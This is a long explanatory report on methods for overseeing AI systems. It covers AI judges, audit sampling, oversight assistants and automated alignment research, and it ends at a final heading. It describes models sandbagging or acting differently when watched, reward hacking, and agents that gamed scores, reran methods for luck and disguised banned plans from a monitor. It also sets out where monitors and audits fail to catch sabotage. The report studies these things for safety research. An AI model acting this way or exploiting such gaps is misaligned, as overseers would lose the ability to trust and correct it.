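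People choose unevenly when they can pick which wrong option to reject. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, showed crowd workers an image with four random labels and asked them to pick one that didn't fit. On one dataset, the workers favoured easily recognised things, such as "pizza" and "torch". Asking about one random option, as Yin and colleagues propose, avoids this problem. But the problem would return if specialists could skip hard questions, because the remaining rejections would mostly be easy ones.

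A complementary label names a category that an item does not belong to. If some categories are drawn more often than others, researchers can correct for this when they know the pattern, as *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) showed. An uneven draw can even help. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model as the labeller and offered it the same four options for every image in a group of similar images. This raised the accuracy of a 100-category image classifier from 6% to 46%. However, estimating the pattern usually takes a few correctly labelled examples per category, and these may not exist for a task that no expert can do.

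### When experts are wrong

Mistaken rejections do more damage as the system improves. The crowd workers in the CLImage study wrongly rejected the true label 2.8% to 5.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. Suppose 4% of specialists' rejections are mistaken. They would then reject 4% of a perfect system's answers. The formula multiplies that by $K-1$ to estimate the error rate, so the system's estimated accuracy would be 88% with four options and 64% with ten. If a system is 90% accurate on four-option questions and its mistakes are unrelated to the specialists', slightly more than half of the answers that specialists reject would be right. Training on those rejections would push the system away from right answers.

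Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If a specialist wrongly confirms an option that the system also chose, the researchers record the wrong answer as correct.

In the CLImage study, the best ten-category image classifier trained on people's rejections reached 38% accuracy, compared with 64% for simulated rejections without mistakes and 83% for ordinary labels. The researchers traced most of the gap between human and simulated rejections to labelling mistakes. The workers earned three cents for every ten images. Specialists would probably be more careful, but they would also face much harder questions.

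### When the system expects a check

Both methods measure how a system behaves during a test. If a system is right 90% of the time when it predicts that its answer will be checked and 70% of the time otherwise, experts who label only test questions will estimate its accuracy at 90%. Labelling more test questions will make them more confident in that estimate but won't correct it. In the oversight games, an attacker could lose on purpose, which would lower its rating and make oversight look easier than it is.

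AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda, calls for tests of whether a model can fake good behaviour during training and evaluation, then behave unsafely in use.

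Partitioned supervision has the advantage of not needing a separate test that the system could recognise. Specialists can judge an option without seeing the system's answer, so a developer can sample questions from ordinary use and send them to specialists after the system has answered. The system could still guess which kinds of question specialists are likely to review, and behave well only on those.

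## AI systems trained to oversee other AI systems, and how people check them

A developer could train a model solely to study another model, rather than use a general-purpose model as an overseer. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is trying to do this. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out the lab's plan for an oversight assistant that answers questions about a particular AI system, called the subject model.

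People want to know when the subject model sandbags (deliberately does worse than it can), whether it has an objective it would deny if asked, whether it treats users differently once it has guessed who they are, and whether it is reward hacking on a given task. They also want to know whether its written reasoning leads to its answer or only justifies one it had already chosen. The assistant's job is to turn such a question into a testable criterion, produce data that meets the criterion, and do both in a way that gives people good reason to trust the result.

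### From a question to a program

Steinhardt proposes writing each question as a short Python program. The program for sandbagging starts with a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems that could belong to a benchmark. An AI model writes 20 tasks that fit the description. The subject model does each task twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label, and another AI model scores the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10. If the average score is more than 1.5 points higher without the label, the program reports a gap.

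Anyone can run this program to see whether a given kind of task produces a gap, but the assistant has to infer from a gap which kinds of task could have caused it. Because a language model predicts what comes next, Transluce puts the description of the tasks last in the record of each run, after the program and whether the gap exceeded 1.5. A model that learns to complete such records learns which tasks make the subject sandbag. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that every well-defined oversight question can take this form.

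He argues that training data of this kind can never be wrong, because the answers come from running the code. The answers do accurately record what the program printed, but the program may not have measured sandbagging. A subject model that recognises tests without a label would do equally badly both times, so its scores would show no gap. The skill scores come from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model that may not be able to tell excellent code from good code.

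Some of the gaps an assistant finds will be due to chance. Suppose the gap on a single task varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over 20 tasks would then exceed 1.5 points about once in 80 tries, so an assistant that searched 1,000 kinds of task would produce about a dozen false alarms. Rerunning the program on fresh tasks would expose nearly all of them, which is a good reason for the assistant to provide its code along with its answer.

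### How Transluce would train the assistant

Most of the assistant's knowledge would come from mid-training, a large extra round of next-word prediction. Transluce wants about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, which would produce a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). An AI system would write the programs from experiments described in some 10,000 machine-learning papers. Misreading a paper wouldn't matter, since the records show what the code actually did. The choice of inputs matters more because it determines which answers the assistant will consider likely.

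Some behaviours are so rare that a well-informed guess will almost never produce them. Transluce would therefore add reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can calculate. The assistant proposes a distribution $q$ over prompts $x$ and responses $y$, sees how it scored, and tries again. Its reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\log p_0(x)+\log p_S(y\mid x)-\log q(x,y)+\lambda\,\text{Judge}(x,y)\right]$$

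The first term favours natural prompts, and the second favours responses that the subject model is likely to give. The third favours variety, so that the assistant finds a range of cases rather than a single unusual one. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, favours cases in which an AI judge sees the behaviour. In Steinhardt's hypothetical example, the assistant is looking for prompts that make the subject model switch languages without being asked. A prompt that requests a switch fails because the switch is no longer spontaneous, but one that asks what a grandmother's Spanish proverb means works better.

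In post-training, the assistant learns to take a question in ordinary language and return a program, an explanation of why the program fits the question, proposed inputs and a record of the runs. People would write some of the questions and rate the results. Transluce's target is for human evaluators to find the programs and explanations accurate for most questions. This target is modest, because an assistant that was accurate on 60% of questions would meet it and still give two users in five a program that doesn't measure what they asked about.

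The reward calculation requires the subject model's exact probabilities, and many of the programs read or alter the model's internal activity. Outside auditors would therefore need the company's help to use the full method on a commercial model. The experiments also used only one subject model, so a company that releases new models every few weeks would have to repeat them or show that the assistant's knowledge carries over.

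### The plan for testing it cheaply

Early language models often performed no better than chance on a task until they reached a certain size, and then improved steadily. A small oversight assistant's failure at a hard task is therefore weak evidence against training such assistants. Transluce plans to use tasks of graded difficulty and measures that should improve smoothly even while the success rate is still zero. It has published what it expects to see at each stage.

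| Stage | Training | Approximate size | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few separate tasks | 10,000 records, 1–8 billion parameters | Easy tasks improve, hard ones begin to move |
| 2 | About 100 tasks together | 100,000 records, 8–30 billion | Broad training helps on the stage 1 tasks |
| 3 | The same, scaled up | 1–10 million records, 30–100 billion | Beats baselines, then the stage 1 results, without task-specific training |
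| 4 | Reinforcement learning on finding behaviours | – | Approaches evolutionary search with the same computing |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task | – | Beats training on each kind separately |

Steinhardt's talk *Oversight Foundation Models* (2026), given on 1 September, presented the first results. By then the team had trained assistants of up to 1.1 trillion parameters, about eleven times the largest size in the July plan, and had worked out scaling laws for hard tasks such as eliciting a specified behaviour. A scaling law predicts how much a larger assistant will improve, but not whether it will find the failures that matter, which depends on the programs and the judges inside them.

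### Unverifiable verdicts and training against the overseer

A reward hack subtle enough to fool expert programmers would probably also fool the judge in a Python program, so it is unclear how to train an assistant to catch one. The hope is that complicated failures consist of simpler parts that people can check, and that an assistant that understands the parts will recognise the whole. Results from related research are discouraging. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, including training on easy cases in the hope that good behaviour carries over to hard ones. No method did reliably well on the three realistic difficulties in the tests.

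The other worry is that training the subject model against the assistant's verdicts could leave only the cheating that the assistant misses. If the subject has a hundred ways of cheating and the assistant detects ninety, training could eliminate those ninety and leave the other ten, or even make the ten more common, since they still earn rewards. The next audit would then find nothing. Using the assistant only for audits preserves its value as evidence but gives up much of its usefulness. A developer could train against one assistant and audit with another, but that works only if the two miss different things.

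A detector can also affect training indirectly. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a lie detector to select suspicious answers for expensive, trusted reviewers, and tested this on models of up to 405 billion parameters. The reviewers see only the answers the detector flags, so they can't catch the lies it misses.

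### Putting internal activity into words

Overseers who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may soon see less of what matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining what happens inside models to work that can improve safety within 18 months.

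*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool uses two copies of the model, trained together. One turns a snapshot of the model's activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to recover the numbers using only the description. More accurate recovery means that the description contains more of the information in the snapshot.

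During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Transluce's labelled test would miss this sort of awareness. But the training rewards accurate recovery, not truth, so a description could in principle carry the right information in misleading words. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

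### When may an AI judge replace a human rater?

Transluce's programs rely on AI judges at nearly every step, as does much other AI research. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a rule for deciding when such a judge may replace human raters. Researchers usually report how often the judge matches the majority of raters, but individual raters don't always match the majority either, so it is hard to know whether 85% agreement is good. The proposed test compares the judge with each rater on equal terms. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items that all of them have labelled.

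Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each marked the same 100 chatbot replies as honest or deceptive, and so has an AI judge.

1. Set Ana's labels aside.
2. On each reply, see whether Ana or the AI judge matches Ben and Chloe better. The closer one gets a point, and both get a point if they tie.
3. Subtract Ana's points from the AI judge's. Because AI labels are cheap, the judge may trail by a small margin, here 10 points. It beats Ana if a statistical test shows that it is not trailing by that much.
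4. Do the same for Ben and for Chloe, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The AI judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Rater set aside | AI judge closer | Rater closer | Tie | AI judge's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 8 | 80 | +4 | 0.001 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 83 | +1 | 0.005 |
| Chloe | 2 | 8 | 90 | −6 | 0.10 |

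The AI judge passes because it beats Ana and Ben. It trails Chloe by six points, and 100 replies are too few to show that the true gap is under ten. A developer who could hire more people like Chloe might still prefer them to the AI judge.

The number 8 appears in every row because, with three raters and yes-or-no labels, a rater can be closer to the other two than the AI judge is only where all three raters agree and the judge differs. The test counts those eight replies against the judge but can't establish who was right, which is a serious limitation for tasks that are hard to supervise. An AI judge would lose points for spotting a deception that all the raters missed, and a judge that made the same mistakes as the raters would pass easily.

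At least one AI model passed on nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, using at least one of the prompting methods tried. A later study with 20 datasets, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to AI judges. It adapted the test to data in which different people label different items, as in 11 of its datasets. This version repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI judge's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 if each judge used its best prompt. Results varied greatly by task, with all the judges passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none passing on a dataset about loneliness, where the human labellers agreed closely.

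Omar and colleagues could compare the test with the truth on one set of images that had independent labels. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a judge that answers at random can pass once human agreement drops below 0.1. They recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs fell below that level.

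### How many items must people label too?

For the replacement decision, Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items with several human labels often suffice. Yes-or-no labels need more.

A developer who uses an AI judge can correct its average score with a small set of human labels. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. People also label a random 200 of them and approve 74%, while the judge approves 82% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is eight points too high on this sample, so the corrected figure for all 10,000 is 72%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human labels for this method and warns against using the same items to adjust the judge's prompt, because that would make the judge's bias look smaller than it is.

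*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's errors can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This is usually the case when the model being evaluated is one of the strongest new ones.

Simple agreement can be badly misleading when failures are rare. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an AI judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. It had called all 105 faithful and missed the only three inaccuracies. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

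$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A judge that always answers "faithful" would agree 102 times out of 105, which is also the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement ($p_o$) therefore equals chance agreement ($p_e$), and kappa is zero. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 AI judges, and on one widely used benchmark every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement.

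*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI systems that check test items about grammar. The systems matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of the items, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty items, while a single person found 47%. AI judges may also lean towards approval when they err. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) used an AI judge to check facts in meeting summaries. When the judge disagreed with two people who agreed with each other, it had accepted something they rejected in 87% to 94% of cases.

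### When similar judges agree

Several AI judges seem safer than one. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* takes the case of ten judges, eight of which call a search result relevant. If each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the eight are right are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{8-2}\approx 161 \text{ to } 1$$

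If a panel of AI models votes eight to two, but the eight are near-copies of one model and the two are near-copies of another, the vote amounts to one against one, and each side is equally likely to be right. Real panels fall between this case and full independence, since models that share training data or instructions tend to share mistakes.

Amazon's method learns from past votes which judges tend to vote alike and gives less weight to their agreement. It needs no human labels. With ten judges, it was more accurate than weighting each judge by its estimated reliability, scoring 91.2% versus 82.0% at judging relevance, 79.2% versus 69.4% at spotting toxic text, and 80.6% versus 73.7% at assessing summaries.

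Kohli found much less room for improvement with his panel of nine models. Established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and truly independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Both results can hold because the methods and tasks differ. If all the judges make the same mistake, no weighting of their votes can correct it. Choosing different judges may help more. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (Apollo Research, 2026) found that mixing models from several companies worked better than asking one model repeatedly.

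Agreement between models is also a poor substitute for checking them against people. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a pilot on astronomy research questions in which models agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.6, three times their agreement with people. The people also agreed poorly with one another, so the pilot had no firm reference for judging either the models or the people.

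### What a clean audit sample can show

Once an AI judge is at work, people can recheck a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose it has given a million verdicts, and people recheck 1,000 and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the sample leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

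$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{1000}=0.3\%$$

Up to about 3,000 of the million verdicts could therefore be wrong. To lower that limit to 100, people would have to recheck about 30,000 verdicts without finding an error.

A 0.3% error rate is acceptable for some tasks, but it is much more worrying if a few of the errors involve sabotage. Suppose an AI overseer issues a million verdicts on code, and people recheck a random sample of 1,000. If the overseer approved sabotaged code in 20 of those million verdicts, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including any of them. If there were only ten such verdicts, people would have to recheck about 259,000 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

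The calculation also assumes that the people rechecking a wrong verdict will recognise it as wrong. If they notice only 47% of errors, the share of faulty grammar items that one person found, the limit rises from 3,000 wrong verdicts to about 6,400. If they notice 9%, as the weakest AI checker in that study did, it rises to about 33,000. If a failure is disguised so well that no reviewer would notice it, a clean sample of any size puts no limit on how often it occurs. The sample also doesn't cover later verdicts if the subject model has since changed or has learned when people check.

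Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM RJ via Stratified Sampling* (2026) found that dividing AI verdicts into groups and sampling each group separately cut the number that people had to recheck by up to 85%, with the same confidence in the estimate of overall accuracy. This requires guessing where the errors are, and a wrong guess can lead reviewers to miss the group with the most errors.

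*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows how that can happen. An automatic checker looked up citations written by AI models, and an AI judge reviewed the ones the checker had not confirmed. Together they agreed with hand-checked labels 96% of the time, but a judge that called every citation real might have done as well. The researchers therefore drew a second sample of 150 with more fabrications. The judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it had overruled the checker and called a citation real. The checker was right about only 12 of the 20 citations it had passed as real, which the judge had never examined.

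## Handing alignment research to AI systems

Researchers have more ideas for overseeing AI systems than they have time to test. AI companies therefore hope to hand AI systems part of alignment research, the work of making such systems behave as their developers intend. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes experiments, runs them and evaluates the results. Anthropic published two experiments with such agents in 2026, both on problems whose answers can be scored automatically.

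### A first experiment with weak teachers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels a stronger one's training data. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 study of students who approved faulty programs.) The models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that the agents' methods recovered:

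$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the student's accuracy, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is its teacher's, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the same student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

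The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was also guiding their search, which makes the 0.97 less impressive. Some agents found the right label for a doubtful item by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics problems they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and on coding problems they ran the programs, so they didn't need the weak teacher. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones.

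Trying a method in a new setting is a better test. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but not code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise.

Human guidance helped in one respect, which was giving each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. These agents did better than agents given no direction, which soon converged on a few approaches. Detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance made the results much worse. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, called setting the direction the only meaningful role a person played in the research. A second experiment tested whether people were needed to set the direction.

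### Ten failures with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to reduce one kind of bad behaviour at a time. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same loop:

1. Read the survey, the leaderboard and a file of its own past attempts, and search the web.
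2. Rank a few candidate methods and write a short paper about the best one, before there are any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which is also Opus 4.8, for approval.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, and post the score and code for the other agents to use.

The monitor rejected any method that copied behaviour from Claude or another stronger model, or that used benchmark questions as training data. A second monitor checked that the paper matched the code. The agents couldn't edit the paper after the score came back, so they couldn't invent a justification to fit it.

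Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary mean is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on any one benchmark, its score is zero.

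| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed (%) | Size of larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96 | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82 | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79 | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67 | 1.8× |
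| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60 | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57 | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41 | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40 | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 | 2× |
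| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 | 2× |

The researchers kept one more benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model. For each failure, they then applied whichever leading method scored best on the hidden benchmark to a larger model, and the improvement held. These larger models were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

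Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI system acts out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, which was used to help choose the methods. On Petri, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every type of failure and length of conversation. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over, so having several benchmarks seems to matter a great deal.

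The check for side effects was fairly lenient. It rejected a method only if the model became clearly worse at school and professional exam questions, simple mathematics or following instructions. A modest loss could pass, as could any loss of an ability the researchers didn't measure. A later version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

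In the test closest to the intended use, a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to guide its search, so the 65% is the best of many attempts at the same audit. Anthropic also acknowledges that the ten failures are narrower than those that matter in production.

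Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on a leaderboard. The monitor may have missed some cheating because it was the same model as the agents, Opus 4.8.

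### Twenty-eight researchers with eight hours each

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours and could use AI tools to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The experimenters implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

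The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human proposals closed 20%.

The second comparison favors the agents because it compares the best of their roughly 150 methods in each run with the average of six human ideas. The agents' best method for deception was 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the human proposal closed about 68% of the gap. The human researchers also never saw a score, so they couldn't fix small mistakes. On reward hacking and social bias, all nine human ideas scored zero.

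The agents' early attempts were often no better. On social bias, they took 6.7 hours to find any method that scored above zero without failing the ability check. On jailbreaks, they took 14.5 hours to beat the best of seven human ideas, which had closed only 10% of the gap. Their advantage seems to have come from testing many ideas quickly, and the experiment doesn't show that their typical idea was better than a researcher's. That is still an advantage, especially since an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

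To test whether people should set the direction, the experimenters launched 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 that started without one. An agent given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it if another approach clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either.

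The agents still drew on human ideas, since both groups read the same survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a single technique that people had published in 2023. Without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%, though this compares only one run of each kind. With the literature already available, one more idea added little, and over a long run the starting point may hardly matter. Chen and colleagues say they tested only whether having a person choose the initial direction helps.

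The human ideas in the second experiment were detailed, so the result is also compatible with the first experiment, where broad, varied directions helped but detailed ideas did not. In both experiments, people still decided what to measure.

### The argument that automation could fail unnoticed

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could end in disaster even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. It considers a plan in which agents help people study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the probability is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to study its successor.

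Their starting point is that much of this research is hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would, so they have to measure something else, such as how honestly it answers test questions, and judge what that implies about its behaviour in use. They also have to decide which lines of research to pursue and how strong the evidence is as a whole. Even routine work involves such judgements. For example, an agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide what to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

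If people can't reliably judge this work, they will miss some errors, and the errors are likely to be systematic. Agents trained on human feedback learn to repeat whatever mistakes people approve, and people with the same blind spots then review the results. In other sciences, later experiments usually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

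Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems' errors to be harder to catch than people's. Training has already removed many of the errors that reviewers notice, and agents make others that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may also produce far more work than anyone can read carefully and, eventually, arguments that no person can follow.

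The evidence for this premise is thinner than the evidence for the others. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished a task 29% of the time. These errors are common, but testers caught them. The paper has no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI research.

The last premise is that many results will share the same errors. Copies of one model have the same training, human reviewers have similar biases, and studies borrow one another's methods and assumptions. The judging experiments give this some support, because the errors of two AI models in Shi and colleagues' study overlapped more than those of a model and people. If all four premises hold, a large body of research could pass extensive checks and still wrongly indicate that a model is safe.

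In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about part of the work, because much of alignment research looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This is a fair reply about whether one experiment was done properly, but it is less reassuring about what hundreds of experiments show together.

### Ten studies with one shared flaw

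Good studies can together lead to a bad conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming, and ten studies look for signs of scheming and find none. Each study would always clear a model that isn't scheming, and if its method is sound, it would also clear a scheming model half the time.

Each study assumes that the model can't tell it is being tested. There is a 10% chance that this is false, and in that case a scheming model will behave well and pass. The chance that a scheming model passes any one study is therefore

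$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$$

If the studies relied on ten unrelated assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false, the chance of a scheming model passing all ten would be

$$0.55^{10} \approx 0.0025$$

But they all rely on the same assumption, which is either true for all of them or false for all of them. The chance is really

$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.101$$

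If the odds that a model is scheming start out even, and a scheming model has a chance $p$ of passing every study, then the probability that a model that passes them all is scheming is $p/(1+p)$. A developer who treats the studies as independent will calculate this as about 0.25%, or one in 400. The correct figure is 9.2%, or about one in 11. Ninety more studies that rely on the same assumption would lower it only to 9.1%, while a single study that relies on an unrelated assumption would lower it to 5.3%.

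Decomposition doesn't solve this problem. Ten reviewers who each assess one study can all do the job perfectly and report 0.55 whether or not the studies share an assumption, so the developer can't tell from their reports which calculation to use. Someone still has to judge how the studies depend on one another. That is easy here, but would be much harder with thousands of studies whose connections nobody has mapped. Three studies can even be dependent as a group when every pair is independent.

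Debate has the same problem. A critic can't win by finding a false step, because each study is correct on its own and the mistake lies in how the developer combines them. The critic has to persuade the judge that the studies are connected, and the judge has to decide how strongly, which is much harder than looking up the version number of a software library. If neither debater knows about the shared assumption, neither will raise it.

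Another option is to train agents on related tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and then design better ones. But people would have to judge the new tests to find out whether this worked, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several lines of research, such as having agents condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people can check. They also propose exercises in which one team hides errors in a set of papers and another tries to find them.

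### Where the benchmarks stop

Chen and colleagues cite this argument to explain why they chose failures that already had benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do work that has clear measures of success. They describe an early stage of automation in which agents improve scores while people choose the targets and interpret the results. The experiment's success is therefore compatible with their argument.

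The benchmarks still depend on some judgement. AI models grade some of them, and Petri also relies on AI models. In the first version of their report, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version dropped "objective" and referred to evaluations specified in advance, which people had to choose and validate. If a model can recognise all of these evaluations as tests, good results on a hidden benchmark and on Petri share a flaw, just like the ten studies. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this problem in the Opus 4.8 test by rejecting methods that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

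Agents may soon design the measures too. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck, and Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that automatically turns a few examples of a new failure into an evaluation. This would save much work, but Bowkis and colleagues expect problems here. If an agent designs a flawed measure, every method that other agents develop with it may inherit the flaw.

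Resolution, the nonprofit Irving co-founded, plans to automate alignment research anyway, using theory and experiment to check each other. Researchers would build a theory to explain their results, use it to make predictions, and test those in new experiments. A false result would then have to pass two different kinds of check. In the example of the ten studies, this is like adding the study with an unrelated assumption, which helped far more than adding ninety similar ones. The two checks could still share a mistake, though. If researchers define honesty badly, they may prove a theorem about the wrong property and then build an experiment that measures that same property.

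Resolution also wants experienced researchers to guide the agents, because it thinks current models are much worse than the best people at judging which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing. It is not confident that automation will work in time, and cites Bowkis and colleagues for some of the reasons. Irving and Jacob Pfau, who are among Resolution's founders, co-wrote that paper, so the two groups largely agree about the problem.

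### Testing whether people understand the research

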